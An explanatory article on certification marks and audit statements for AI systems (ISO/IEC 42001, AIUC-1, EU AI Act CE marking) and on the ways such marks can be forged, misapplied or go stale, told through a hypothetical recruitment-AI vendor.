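# Trust marks and certification badges for AI systems, and whether they can be forged

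## What does a certification mark promise, and in what ways can it be faked?

A certification mark is a logo, label or badge meaning that a product, service or organisation meets a stated set of requirements. Familiar examples cover the energy use of a fridge or the way wheat was grown. The mark is normally backed by a certificate that gives the holder's name, the requirements and an expiry date, and the certificate should be based on an assessment that was actually carried out. Marks for artificial intelligence are newer. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) found one government programme already running, in Malta, and others planned by the European Commission and the engineering association IEEE. Since then, the European Union's AI Act has provided for CE marking on high-risk AI systems, by which a provider declares that a product meets EU law. Companies can also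 get a certificate for the way they manage AI under an international standard, ISO/IEC 42001.

### Why buyers want marks

A hypothetical company, Pellworth, sells Screener, an AI tool that reads job applications and passes the highest-ranked ones to a recruiter. A hospital is thinking of buying it to fill nursing posts. The hospital's staff can watch a demonstration and read the brochure, but they can't see what they most need to know, such as whether Screener marks down nurses who trained abroad or took years off to raise children. Using the tool for a year won't tell them much either, because they won't see how well the rejected nurses would have done the job.

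Cihon and colleagues sort such hidden qualities by how hard they are to detect. Bias is a "credence attribute", which outsiders can detect only as a trend over many observations or at great expense. A certifier with tens of thousands of applications could find bias that one hospital can't. Whether Pellworth tested Screener properly before selling it is a "Potemkin attribute", which outsiders can't detect by observation, so someone has to inspect the records.

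Economists call the likely result a market for lemons, after the American slang for a bad used car. Buyers who can't tell good products from bad won't pay extra for good ones, so makers lose their reason to produce them. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, built a small market of this kind in the laboratory. Participants worked on three tasks, one of which was spotting fake hotel reviews. In each of ten rounds, they could hand the decision to one of ten AI systems, some of them poor. Every system had an accuracy score and a data quality score. Some participants saw neither score, some saw only the accuracy score, and one group saw both.

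Participants who saw no scores used AI too little when poor systems were rare and too much when they were common. The accuracy score alone improved people's choices enough to offset a doubling in the number of poor systems. Participants who saw both scores avoided the bad systems, but they handed over only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and lost around 20% compared with handing over everything. A short, incomplete label can therefore help a lot, but these scores were true because the experimenters had set them. The economic theory of disclosure also depends on buyers having reliable information. As Erlei and colleagues explain it, sellers generally reveal their quality voluntarily when disclosure costs nothing and buyers can verify it. If anyone can fake a mark, buyers can't use it to verify quality.

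### The chain behind a mark

The top level is a standard, a document that lists requirements. Its publisher vouches only for the text. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes many of the best-known standards, but it issues no certificates and forbids the use of its logo in connection with certification. If a badge on Pellworth's website combined the ISO logo with the word "certified", a visitor could tell from the badge alone that it was wrong.

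An accreditation body, usually a national one, vouches for certifiers. ISO (2020) defines accreditation as a formal demonstration that a certifier is competent, impartial and consistent at a particular kind of work. ISO (2025) now has a specific rulebook, ISO/IEC 42006, for certifiers of AI management and the accreditation bodies that assess them. The accreditation body has never looked at Screener itself.

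Accreditation bodies check one another by peer evaluation. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF) ran this system for certifiers until 1 January 2026, when a single new organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation, took over, according to IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organisations* (2026). The old marks stay valid during the changeover, so a genuine certificate may currently carry the emblem of a body that no longer exists.

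A certification body's auditors compare an applicant's product or activity with the standard, and if they are satisfied, the body issues a certificate. By doing so, it attests that whatever is in the certificate's scope (the exact product, version, site or activity it covers) met the requirements when the auditors examined it. ISO cautions that this assurance does not by itself amount to a contractual or legal guarantee. The body may keep checking afterwards, which ISO calls surveillance, and it can suspend or withdraw the certificate.

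Pellworth, the certificate holder, is responsible for using the mark only on the right product, with the right wording, and while the certificate is valid. The hospital, as the relying party, vouches for nothing, but it bears the loss if someone further up the chain was careless or lying, and so do the nurses, who probably never saw the mark.

Sources disagree about how much a certifier's accreditation matters. Kuch and Kirmes, writing from Germany's national accreditation body, argue in *AI Certification* that under ISO's vocabulary only an accredited outside body may certify. But the vocabulary's definition of certification requires an independent third party and doesn't require it to be accredited. ISO also tells buyers that accreditation is not compulsory and that a certifier without it may still be reputable, and IAF's *What is certification* describes it as voluntary in most countries.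 ISO's reading of its own text seems the better one. This is awkward for the hospital, because a missing accreditation is a reason to ask questions but doesn't prove that a certificate is worthless.

### Declarations, certificates and audit statements

Many marks don't have the whole chain behind them. ISO distinguishes statements of conformity by who makes them. If Pellworth announces that Screener meets a standard, that is a declaration. Certification has to come from someone who is independent of Pellworth and has no interest in using the product. A statement from a consultant working on Pellworth's behalf and under its control is still a declaration, because the consultant counts as Pellworth.

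Cihon and colleagues call a company's own statement "self-certification" and note that it involves a conflict of interest, which audits and legal liability can reduce. Electropedia, an online dictionary of technical terms, advises against that term in its entry on *first-party attestation* because people confuse it with certification by an outside body. CE marking is the provider's own declaration, but for some products the provider first needs a favourable assessment from a notified body, an outside assessor designated by an EU state.

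An audit attestation is a signed statement by an auditor about what the auditor examined and concluded. It can run to many pages and include exceptions. ISO defines an audit as finding out the extent to which something fulfils the requirements, so an auditor can report partial compliance. For example, an auditor might write that Pellworth followed its own testing procedure for ten of the past twelve releases. When a company reduces such a report to a logo on its home page, it leaves out the exceptions, which the hospital would have wanted to read.

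Certification marks also differ in what the certifier examined. Product certification covers the thing for sale, while management-system certification covers the company's policies, records, responsibilities and complaint handling. *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001*, a joint statement by IAF and ISO about the best-known management standard, warns that the certificate does not imply that the product itself meets any standard. The AI equivalent, ISO/IEC 42001, likewise sets out how an organisation should manage AI-related risks, "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications" (ISO, 2023).

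Certifiers know that customers confuse certification of a management system with certification of a product. BSI's *Management System Standard Certification* lets the British certifier's clients put its mark on websites, vehicles and business cards but not on products, and requires the certificate number underneath so that people can look it up. European Accreditation's *Question 33.10 Product References Primary Packaging* (2017), which answers a query about tomato tins and milk bottles, bars the mark from packaging that touches the food but allows a written statement there if it refers to the management system and not to the food. It isn't obvious how to apply these rules to software. If Pellworth puts its management-system badge on the page where recruiters log in to Screener, that page could count as either company stationery or part of the product.

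The confusion matters more for AI because AI products are hard to certify. Kuch and Kirmes argue that certification procedures exist but agreed ways to measure properties such as bias and robustness do not, so a management-system certificate is the only "trust anchor" available for complex models. If they are right, the genuine certificate a hospital is most likely to see next to Screener's name covers Pellworth's management system rather than Screener itself.

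### Six ways to fake a mark

IAF (2025) issued guidance on counterfeit certificates a few months before it closed. The guidance is not binding, and its lists overlap and are not presented as complete, but they touch on each of six ways Pellworth could mislead the hospital.

The crudest fake is a *copied mark*. Pellworth has never dealt with Orlund, but someone in Pellworth's marketing department saves Orlund's logo from a competitor's website and pastes it under Screener's name, or changes the company name on a PDF of the competitor's certificate. IAF notes that even simple fakes like these deceive people who skip the checks.

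An *invented issuer* takes a little more effort. Pellworth sets up a website for a "Global Council for Fair Hiring AI" and awards itself a certificate, or buys one from someone who runs such councils as a business. Real certifiers have little reason to complain, because the council's logo isn't theirs. IAF also describes issuers that choose names and logos close to those of real bodies, and whole parallel systems outside the recognised one. If a fake accreditor also vouches for the fake certifier, the chain looks complete.

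With an *undeserved certificate*, Orlund is a real, accredited certifier and issues the certificate itself. But its auditor never tested Screener, or tested it only on sample applications that Pellworth had picked, and Screener does mark down nurses who trained abroad.

A *transferred mark* is a genuine certificate applied to something it doesn't cover. Orlund assessed version 3 of Screener for office jobs, but Pellworth shows the certificate beside version 4, which runs on a different model and which the hospital will use for nursing jobs. Presenting a management-system certificate as an assessment of Screener misuses a mark in the same way. IAF counts overstating a certificate's scope as counterfeiting, but with software this can easily happen without bad faith, because version 4 can replace version 3 overnight and the badge stays up unless somebody remembers to remove it.

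Similar neglect produces a *stale mark*. The certificate expired in March, or Orlund revoked it after a complaint, but the badge is still there in June. IAF describes people altering expiry dates to make certificates look valid for longer. Pellworth may not need to alter anything, because a badge usually shows no date.

Finally, a careful buyer at the hospital may click on the badge, which leads to a *fake check page* run by Pellworth. The page has Orlund's colours and an address one letter away from Orlund's own, and it lists certificate number 4471 as valid. This helps keep buyers who check from discovering the other fakes.

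Copied marks and invented issuers are forgeries in the narrow sense, because no legitimate certifier issued what is displayed. A fake check page is also a forgery, but it imitates the means of verifying a mark rather than the mark itself. Transferred and stale marks start from a real certificate that was accurate for another product or an earlier date. A buyer can catch all of these by finding the real registry, which is the certifier's searchable list of valid certificates, and reading the entry closely. This check won't expose an undeserved certificate, because the registry lists it as valid.

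### What a digital signature can catch

Some of this faking consists of editing files, and cryptography offers a good defense against that. The defense starts with a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from the whole file. With the widely used SHA-256 method, the hash is 64 characters long, whatever the size of the file. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody has a practical way to make a different file that matches it.

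The SHA-256 hash of a file containing only the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", without a full stop, begins d7a8fbb3. With the full stop added, the hash begins ef537f25, and the rest of it is different too. Changing a certificate's expiry date from 2026 to 2028 changes its hash in a similar way.

The hash alone won't protect the hospital if both the certificate and the hash come from Pellworth, because Pellworth can edit the file and calculate a new hash. So Orlund adds a digital signature. Orlund keeps a secret key, in effect a very long number, and publishes a matching public key. It calculates the hash of the certificate and combines it with the secret key to produce the signature, which is sent with the file. The hospital's software calculates the hash of the file it received, then uses the public key to test whether the signature matches that hash. If Pellworth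 has changed the date, the test fails, and Pellworth can't make a valid new signature without Orlund's secret key.

A successful test shows only that whoever holds that key signed exactly this file. The hospital still has to find out whether the key is Orlund's, since the Global Council for Fair Hiring AI can make keys too. Website certificates exist to settle that kind of question, but forgers have obtained false ones. Browsers therefore came to rely on transparency logs, which are public records that people can add to but can't secretly change. The signature on an old certificate also still passes the test after Orlund revokes the certificate or Pellworth ships version 4.

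Suppose, though, that the hospital's buyer types in Orlund's address by hand, finds the certificate in the registry, confirms the accreditation, compares the scope with the version on offer, checks the date and verifies the signature. Everything is in order, yet Screener still marks down nurses who trained abroad. The checks show that Orlund issued the certificate, but they can't show whether Screener deserved it.

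Cihon and colleagues would call this a false positive, a mismatch between symbol and substance. Their remedies all concern the audit, which should be repeated and carried out by qualified, independent assessors who collect their own evidence instead of depending on the applicant's documents. IAF's definition of a counterfeit includes certificates from bodies that skipped the audit, but it also requires an intent to mislead. It therefore excludes an honest but sloppy audit, though the hospital is no better off for that distinction.

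It can even be hard to tell whether an AI system deserves its certificate. Kuch and Kirmes, writing before ISO/IEC 42006 came out, found no agreed threshold for how much bias in a dataset is acceptable or for what makes a model robust. Suppose Screener puts forward foreign-trained nurses at 90% of the rate of other equally qualified nurses. One certifier might refuse the certificate and another grant it, both in good faith. A third that only wanted Pellworth's fee could also grant it and give the same reasons as the second.

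## Which marks and audit statements exist for AI systems?

*Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) lists certificates among the ways of governing AI, but warns that people may forge them and that it is hard to check whether one is authentic. Pellworth could now get a certificate for the way it manages AI, have an outside company attack one of its AI agents every three months, apply for a testing company's mark, or run a free government toolkit and publish the results. The hospital would find some of these much easier to check than others.

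### ISO/IEC 42001 certificates

These certificates are backed by the whole chain, from standard to accreditation body. The German testing company DEKRA (2025) announced on 4 November 2025 that ANAB, an American accreditation body, had accredited it to certify companies' management of AI. Two weeks later BSI (2025) announced the same accreditation from the British body, UKAS, in addition to an earlier one from the Dutch body, RvA. BSI also described a rush of firms advertising AI audits, which raised the question of a "wild west" of unaccredited providers. BSI profits if buyers share that worry, but the invented issuers described above show that it has some basis.

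The ISO 42001 certification audit has two stages. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, the first usually takes a day or two, during which auditors read documents and meet the people in charge. The second typically follows four to twelve weeks later, when auditors test whether the arrangements work in practice. Under ISO's general rules for certifiers of management systems, the certificate is then valid for three years, with a surveillance audit at least once a year.

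At Pellworth, the auditors would ask who is responsible for Screener, how the company assesses risks, where its data comes from and what happens after a complaint. If Pellworth's procedure requires a bias test before each release, they would check the records of those tests. They wouldn't normally run a few thousand nurses' applications through Screener themselves, so a company with a lenient bias threshold and well-kept records could pass.

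The wording of announcements can hide this. DEKRA's vice president for North America called the certificate "independent proof that an AI program meets rigorous, internationally recognized requirements". "Program" here means a company's arrangements for governing AI, but a hurried buyer could easily think it means a piece of software.

The hospital can look up a certificate as described earlier, but confirming the certifier's accreditation needs some care, because accreditation applies to a particular legal entity and a particular kind of work. For example, ANAB accredited DEKRA Certification, Inc., not every company with DEKRA in its name.

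### AIUC-1 and the accountants

AIUC-1 comes closer to what the hospital is buying. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched it in 2025 for AI agents, which are systems that can take actions such as issuing refunds or sending emails, as well as answer questions. It has more than 50 controls, or safeguards that a company must have in place, according to Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. According to Sigman (2026), in *What is AIUC-1?*, it covers one deployment of one agent, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 covers how a company governs all its AI. Sigman works for Schellman, the first firm that AIUC approved as an auditor.

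Sigman describes four steps, which together take most companies four to eight weeks. AIUC's staff first look for gaps in the applicant's safeguards and help to close them. Next, AIUC attacks the agent, for example with prompt injection, which hides instructions in a document or message that the agent will read. An outside auditor then examines the evidence. Lastly, AIUC reviews the results and issues the certificate. The certificate is valid for 12 months if AIUC repeats the technical tests at least every three months, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page by Fin, a company that sells AI customer-service agents.

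The certificate's scope can be narrow. KPMG (2026) announced in August that it was the first of the four biggest accounting firms to get the certificate, after more than 900 technical tests. The certificate covers only KPMG's aIQ Capture platform, so it is no evidence about any other AI that KPMG uses.

According to Zeltser, AIUC-1 contains no definition of an AI agent, which leaves vendors free to choose what they call an agent and which of their agents they put forward. In July 2026, in comments to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, AIUC defined an agent as software that pursues a goal set from outside and can choose and carry out actions with some autonomy. Screener only ranks applications, so it might not qualify. But Pellworth could add an agent that books interviews, get that certified, and put the badge on the front page of the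 whole product, even though the ranking, the part that could harm the nurses, would be untested.

Pellworth would also choose and pay its auditor. Sensiba, which has provisional approval, names five other firms Pellworth could use, including BDO and Grant Thornton. BSI also audits operational controls for the scheme. AIUC approves these auditors itself, without the backing of a national accreditation body. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* lists BSI's three accreditations for ISO/IEC 42001 among the reasons to choose BSI for AIUC-1. The statement is accurate and names the standard, but those accreditations don't cover AIUC-1.

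Zeltser's larger worry is that AIUC writes the requirements, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. He compares this with credit rating, where companies pay the agencies that rate them, an arrangement that contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. According to Sigman, AIUC also helps applicants fix their shortcomings before it tests them. ISO's rules forbid certifiers of management systems from consulting for the companies they certify.

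AIUC's founders reply that the insurance creates an opposing incentive, because AIUC loses money when a certified agent causes a loss. This is a fair answer for an agent that pays out the wrong refunds, since the customer notices and files a claim. The answer is weaker for Screener, because a nurse who never hears back from a hospital rarely learns why. There may then be no claim, and AIUC would have little financial reason to look for the problem.

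A certified company receives a certificate, a full audit report and a badge, according to PowerToFly's *AIUC-1 explained*. The hospital would see the badge and have to ask Pellworth for the certificate and report. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to request the evidence from the latest quarterly retest, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

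In October 2026 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) teamed up with AIUC on an offering that the partners present as the first comprehensive independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). According to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026), it combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, an accountant's report on how a company protects the data in its care. The Professions Cloud described the offering as launched, but the AICPA's own magazine, the Journal of Accountancy, reported that it is in a pilot phase and that the full launch should come in early 2027. A vendor that shows a combined certificate in December 2026 without being in the pilot would therefore need to explain it.

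### Marks from Nemko and IEEE, and a toolkit from Singapore

Nemko, a testing and certification company with about 90 years of experience in physical products, offers an AI Trust Mark. In *Why Waiting for AI Standards Could Cost You*, Fernández Peñalver (2025) presents the mark on Nemko's behalf as a way for companies to start collecting evidence for the AI Act before official European standards are ready. It draws on the Act's obligations, ISO/IEC 42001 and a risk management framework from the American standards agency NIST. Fernández Peñalver calls the mark evidence of a completed audit but gives no period of validity and no place to look it up, so a buyer would have to ask Nemko to confirm it.

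A buyer could also mistake a mark that draws on the AI Act for proof that a product complies with the Act. The mark does not show this, and Fernández Peñalver claims only that the evidence will later be useful for the assessments the law requires.

IEEE was still planning its scheme when Cihon and colleagues wrote, and now runs it under the name CertifAIEd. IEEE-authorised assessors examine AI products for accountability, transparency, privacy and bias, and IEEE has an online credential site for the programme. It uses the same name to certify people trained to do these assessments, which makes it easy to transfer a mark from a person to a product. If one of Pellworth's engineers passes the IEEE exam and the marketing department puts the logo next to Screener, the credential is genuine but does not cover the product.

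Singapore's AI Verify, sometimes mentioned alongside these schemes, is a testing framework rather than a certificate. Its software toolkit, open source since 2023, lets a company test its own system and produce a report. Lu and colleagues classed it as a risk assessment tool, and their example of a Singaporean trust mark was a separate data protection scheme. In the terms used above, a published AI Verify report is a declaration. An outsider with the same model and data could repeat the tests, but the hospital has neither. If Pellworth displays an "AI Verify certified" badge, the hospital can tell from the wording that it is false, because AI Verify doesn't issue certificates.

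| Scheme | Who issues it | What they examine | How long it lasts | How an outsider can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A certification body, ideally an accredited one | The company's management of AI | Three years, with surveillance at least yearly | Certifier's registry, then the accreditation body |
| AIUC-1 | AIUC, after an outside firm's audit | One agent deployment: its safeguards and its behaviour under attack | 12 months, with tests at least every three | A badge; the vendor can supply the audit report and latest test results |
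| AICPA and AIUC offering | Pilot; full launch due in early 2027 | SOC 2 matters plus AIUC-1 | Not settled before launch | Ask whether the vendor is in the pilot |
| Nemko AI Trust Mark | Nemko | A product, against a mix of the AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework | No period announced with the mark | A logo; ask Nemko |
| IEEE CertifAIEd | IEEE, through authorised assessors | An AI product's ethics (a separate credential covers people) | Ask IEEE for the expiry date | IEEE's credential site |
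| AI Verify | Nobody; the company reports its own results | Whatever system the company tests | No certificate, so no expiry | Read the report, or repeat the tests given access |

BSI, DEKRA, AIUC and Nemko don't mention a digitally signed certificate that the hospital's software could check when they describe their schemes. Where a check exists, a person has to do it by visiting the right website or asking the right company.

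### Reports by outside assessors at AI developers

The companies that build the most capable models have begun to let outside organisations test them, and these organisations publish written reports instead of awarding marks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, tests models from developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic and publishes its own reports on them. Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in AI systems, tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in 2024.

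An assessor depends on the developer for access to an unreleased model, so the developer can set conditions, such as a right to remove confidential details from the report or delay its publication. By the time a delayed report appears, the developer may have released a newer model.

These statements are harder to misuse than a badge in one respect, because a reader can find the full text on the assessor's site. A company could still quote only a reassuring sentence from a critical report, or put "independently assessed by METR" on a product METR never examined.

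### The case for certification, and what a badge leaves out

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026), published by the Digital Trust Council in July, makes the fullest recent argument that an independent certificate would be better than this assortment. It starts from the market for lemons and adds that investors, like buyers, struggle to tell which developers take safety seriously. It cites a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners in which 73% thought companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 27% felt they had the expertise in-house.

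Developers could instead publish more about their own systems, but Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that this puts candid developers at a disadvantage. If Pellworth discloses that Screener ranks foreign-trained nurses too low, lawyers and competitors can use that against it, while a rival that keeps quiet avoids that risk. A certifier can get around this problem by reading the damaging evidence in private and publishing only a conclusion.

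A comparison of ten existing instruments, including laws, standards and labels, found that none requires evidence that an AI system benefits the people it serves. ISO/IEC 42001 scored well on assurance but was rated "none" for its value as a signal to the market. Only the Digital Trust Label, a Swiss scheme, was rated "strong" on that. These ratings are the researchers' own judgements, and the "none" for ISO/IEC 42001 seems harsh, since companies such as KPMG advertise their certificates to customers. Still, the finding about benefits looks solid, since most of these instruments were built to control risk.

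One proposed certificate would cover the deployed system and depend partly on its results in use. A body with no conflict of interest with the AI industry would issue it. The certificate would have tiers, like the four levels of LEED, the American rating for green buildings. The lowest tier would rely on evidence that responsible developers already collect, and the higher ones would require proof of good outcomes.

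They reply to the objection that the measurements don't exist yet by saying that leading AI laboratories already produce test results, monitoring logs and incident records that a third party could verify. That is much less true of a small vendor like Pellworth. Such records also wouldn't settle the hardest question about Screener, because nobody observes how well the rejected nurses would have done the job. They answer the objection that this is a task for the law by saying that law sets the minimum but moves slowly, and they point to a Connecticut act of June 2026 that creates a pilot programme for independent verifiers of AI. They concede that a certificate changes little if buyers ignore it. They therefore propose writing it into purchasing rules and insurance pricing, since SOC 2 spread because corporate customers insisted on it.

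If that works, forging the certificate will also become more profitable. Papakonstantinou and colleagues list five requirements for a sound scheme, including comparable results and independent governance. None of them covers how a buyer would confirm that a displayed tier is real, although anyone can copy a gold badge as easily as a bronze one.

Another weakness of a genuine badge is that it reduces many findings to a single yes or no. Tiers help only a little. LEED lets a building make up for a weak area with a strong one, and an AI scheme built the same way could put two products in the same tier when one has excellent security and the other has thorough bias tests, and the hospital needs to know which is which. The certifier's discretion also leaves customers less informed, because the details that Pellworth would rather keep from its competitors are often the ones its customers most need.

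AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, its comments to the Financial Stability Board, proposes a better model, though for the records of banks and other financial institutions rather than for AIUC's own badge. The record would identify the tested configuration, the date and scope of the tests, any unresolved findings and the changes that require a new assessment. It would also give a status with more than two possible values, such as approved, conditionally approved, restricted, suspended or due for reassessment. AIUC adds that certification does not guarantee safety, and that relying heavily on a few assessors can spread the same false confidence across many institutions.

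Simple badges have some value because few recruiters will read an audit report, and a single accuracy score did a lot of good in the laboratory market described earlier. A badge can also link to a detailed record, so it doesn't have to replace one. If Screener's record said "restricted: office jobs only", the hospital could learn in about five seconds that it shouldn't use Screener to hire nurses.

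## Can anyone put a CE marking on an AI system?

Unlike the marks described so far, CE marking is compulsory for AI systems that the EU's AI Act classifies as high-risk. The company that sells the system, which the Act calls the provider, adds the marking itself rather than receiving it from an authority, so anyone can paste it into a web page. To use it lawfully, a provider must first complete an assessment, sign a declaration and, for most systems, register the system in an EU database.

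High-risk systems fall into two groups. The first is AI that is, or is a safety part of, a product needing outside assessment under the EU laws listed in the Act's Annex I, such as those on medical devices, lifts and toys. The second covers uses in the eight areas listed in Annex III: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. Screener belongs in the second group because it filters job applications, which comes under employment.

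### Who does the assessment

In seven of the eight Annex III areas, the provider assesses its own system. *Article 43*, a page in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires providers outside biometrics to use a procedure called internal control, which involves no notified body. Pellworth would check that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements and review its own technical documentation for Screener. It would then confirm that its design process and its plan for monitoring Screener after sale match the documentation. Nobody outside the company has to read any of this before the hospital buys the product. Pellworth can also pay Orlund for a voluntary certificate, but that can't replace internal control.

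The Commission may later move these areas to notified bodies. It must first consider how well internal control protects people and whether notified bodies have enough staff and money for the work.

Biometric systems, such as software that picks faces out of a crowd, follow a different rule, which depends on harmonised standards. These are European standards that the Commission has accepted as a way of meeting the Act's requirements. A provider that has applied them in full can choose between internal control and a notified body. It must use a notified body if it applied only part of a standard, if the Commission restricted the relevant part, or if there are neither standards nor the Commission's substitute for them (common specifications). The standards are running late, so a company selling face recognition might have to use a notified body. When police, immigration or asylum authorities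 will use the system, a public market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.

For Annex I products, the provider follows the procedure required by existing product law, with the AI Act's requirements added to it. AI in such a product counts as high-risk only if the older law already demands outside assessment. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) argue that the resulting classification doesn't take enough account of risks specific to AI. This seems right, since lawmakers wrote most of the older rules with other dangers in mind. Kuch and Kirmes, both cited earlier, and their two co-authors are members of Germany's accreditation body.

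### The declaration and the letters

Once the assessment is complete, Pellworth draws up an EU declaration of conformity. Under Annex V of the Act, the declaration must name the system and the provider, state that the provider alone is responsible for issuing it, list the standards used and identify any notified body and certificate. The person who signs it must give their name and job title. According to the European Commission's *Article 47*, the provider takes responsibility for compliance by drawing up the declaration, and must keep it available to national authorities for ten years.

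The signature can be electronic, but ink on paper will do. A buyer's software therefore can't count on finding anything it can check.

The provider then adds the letters CE. The European Commission's *Article 48* lets a software provider use a digital marking if people can easily reach it through the system's interface, a machine-readable code or other electronic means. Screener's marking could go on the page where recruiters log in. If a notified body took part in the assessment, its identification number must follow the letters and appear in any advertising that mentions the CE marking.

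A CE marking can refer to several laws at once. From December 2027, many software products will need one under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which deals with security. A reader who sees "CE" on a program won't know whether the marking concerns bias, hacking or both without opening the declaration, which has to identify the laws it covers.

### What the hospital can look up

The notified body's number has four digits, and anyone can look it up in NANDO, the Commission's public list, to see which products that body may assess. The hospital can learn little from a missing number, since Screener shouldn't have one. An AI Act notified body number on Screener would be a warning sign, because the law doesn't provide for notified bodies in recruitment.

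The second thing to look for is the declaration. Article 47 requires Pellworth to give the authorities a copy on request, but doesn't mention customers. However, the European Commission's *Annex VIII* requires providers to submit a copy to the EU database, so the hospital should be able to read it there. The entry also gives the system's intended purpose, its status, the countries where it is on sale and the instructions for use. If the listed purpose is "office jobs", the hospital has found a transferred mark.

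Pellworth fills in this entry itself, so a false declaration will look the same in the database as a true one. But the entry does put the company's claims on record, where competitors, journalists and rejected applicants can read them. The Commission runs the database, so a genuine page should be under the europa.eu domain, which makes a convincing fake page harder to build.

Where a notified body has issued a certificate, the provider supplies its type, number and expiry date, and uploads a scanned copy. A scan is weak evidence because a forger could change a date on the page before scanning it. Even if the notified body signed the original file digitally, the signature won't match a scan of a printout. The hospital would still have to ask the notified body to confirm the certificate, using contact details from NANDO instead of those on the certificate.

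Under Article 49 of the Act, systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a secure section of the EU database that only the Commission and certain authorities can read. Critical infrastructure systems go into national registers, and AI in Annex I products doesn't have to be in the database.

| System | Who assesses it | Notified body number after "CE" | Where the entry is |
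|---|---|---|---|
| Education, employment, essential services, justice | The provider | None | Public EU database |
| Critical infrastructure | The provider | None | National register |
| Law enforcement, migration | The provider | None | Closed section of the EU database |
| Biometrics, harmonised standards applied in full | The provider or a notified body | Only if a notified body took part | Public, except for police and border uses |
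| Other biometrics | A notified body, or a public authority for police and migration uses | Yes, if a notified body took part | Public, except for police and border uses |
| AI in Annex I products | Whoever the product law requires | Depends on the product law | No entry required under the AI Act |

The third row is the most worrying because a company can assess its own crime-prediction tool, and the people the police use it on can't look up the declaration.

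A provider can also conclude that its product falls into an Annex III area but isn't high-risk, for instance because it only does a narrow clerical task. The product then needs no CE marking, though the provider still has to register. The original Act would have required the provider to publish a short summary of its reasons, but an amendment in July 2026 removed that requirement before it took effect. The provider now only has to state which legal condition it relies on, so outsiders have less to dispute.

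### When the rules start

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems because the standards were late and many countries hadn't set up the necessary authorities. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026 for Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027 for Annex I products.

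The postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. The rules on assessment, declaration, marking and registration are in Section 5, so on a literal reading they have applied since 2 August 2026. But they have almost nothing to apply to, because the postponed sections determine which systems are high-risk (Section 1), set the requirements that a declaration has to confirm (Section 2), and require providers to mark and register their systems (Section 3). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) also describes the postponement as covering Sections 1 to 3. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes it more loosely as a delay to the bulk of the chapter. The firm expects companies to use the time to learn the assessment procedures. Both readings suggest that, in practice, compulsory marking begins on the postponed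 dates.

An AI Act CE marking on Screener in December 2026 should make the hospital suspicious. The EU's general rules forbid CE marking on products that no EU law requires to carry it. Pellworth could reply that it had added the marking early, but the company would still be declaring that Screener meets requirements that don't yet apply.

A missing mark won't prove much after 2027 either. If Pellworth starts selling Screener before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same type and model without an assessment until it significantly changes the design. Providers of systems meant for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. So for a while a hospital could compare two recruitment tools, one with a CE marking and one lawfully without, and the second might have been tested better.

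### Which notified bodies may assess what

The Omnibus also added Annex XIV to the Act, a list of codes for what each notified body may assess. Eleven codes correspond to product laws, such as those on toys or medical devices. Three cover biometric systems, which identify people remotely, sort them into categories, or recognise their emotions. Eight cover types of technology, such as image processing, generative AI, and "emerging" kinds including agents. A country that designates a notified body must use these codes to tell the Commission and other member states what the body may assess. A body with codes for medical devices and image processing couldn't lawfully certify an emotion-recognition system.

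No code covers recruitment, education or policing, because no notified body assesses those. Any "notified body certificate" for Screener under the AI Act is therefore false. Buyers who know to check the codes should find such errors easily.

Probably few notified bodies, if any, have been designated under the Act so far. A country first needs an authority to designate them, and the European Parliament and Council cited delays in setting up national authorities as one reason for the postponement. Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, expected that procedures for designating its members under the Act might start in early 2027. A company that advertises an AI Act certificate from a notified body in December 2026 should be able to name the body, and the hospital can look for it in NANDO.

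As a stopgap, notified bodies already approved under the older product laws may assess the AI in those products if their earlier approval covered certain points, including independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The Omnibus isn't quite consistent about whether their power to assess AI ends then. Its introduction describes a power that lasts 18 months, but the amended article sets only the deadline for applying. If the power does end, a body still waiting for designation would have to stop these assessments six months before the rules for Annex I products begin.

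Even with enough notified bodies, the provider would normally choose and pay its own. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised this reliance on private assessors hired by the companies they assess. The Omnibus introduces what looks like a better design for a small group of systems, mainly those in which the same company made both the product and the underlying general-purpose model, and those built into very large online platforms. If such a system needs outside assessment, the Commission's AI Office is responsible, and the notified body acts on the Commission's behalf. The provider still pays the notified body directly, but the Commission can take the work away if the body does it badly.

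### False certificates for masks

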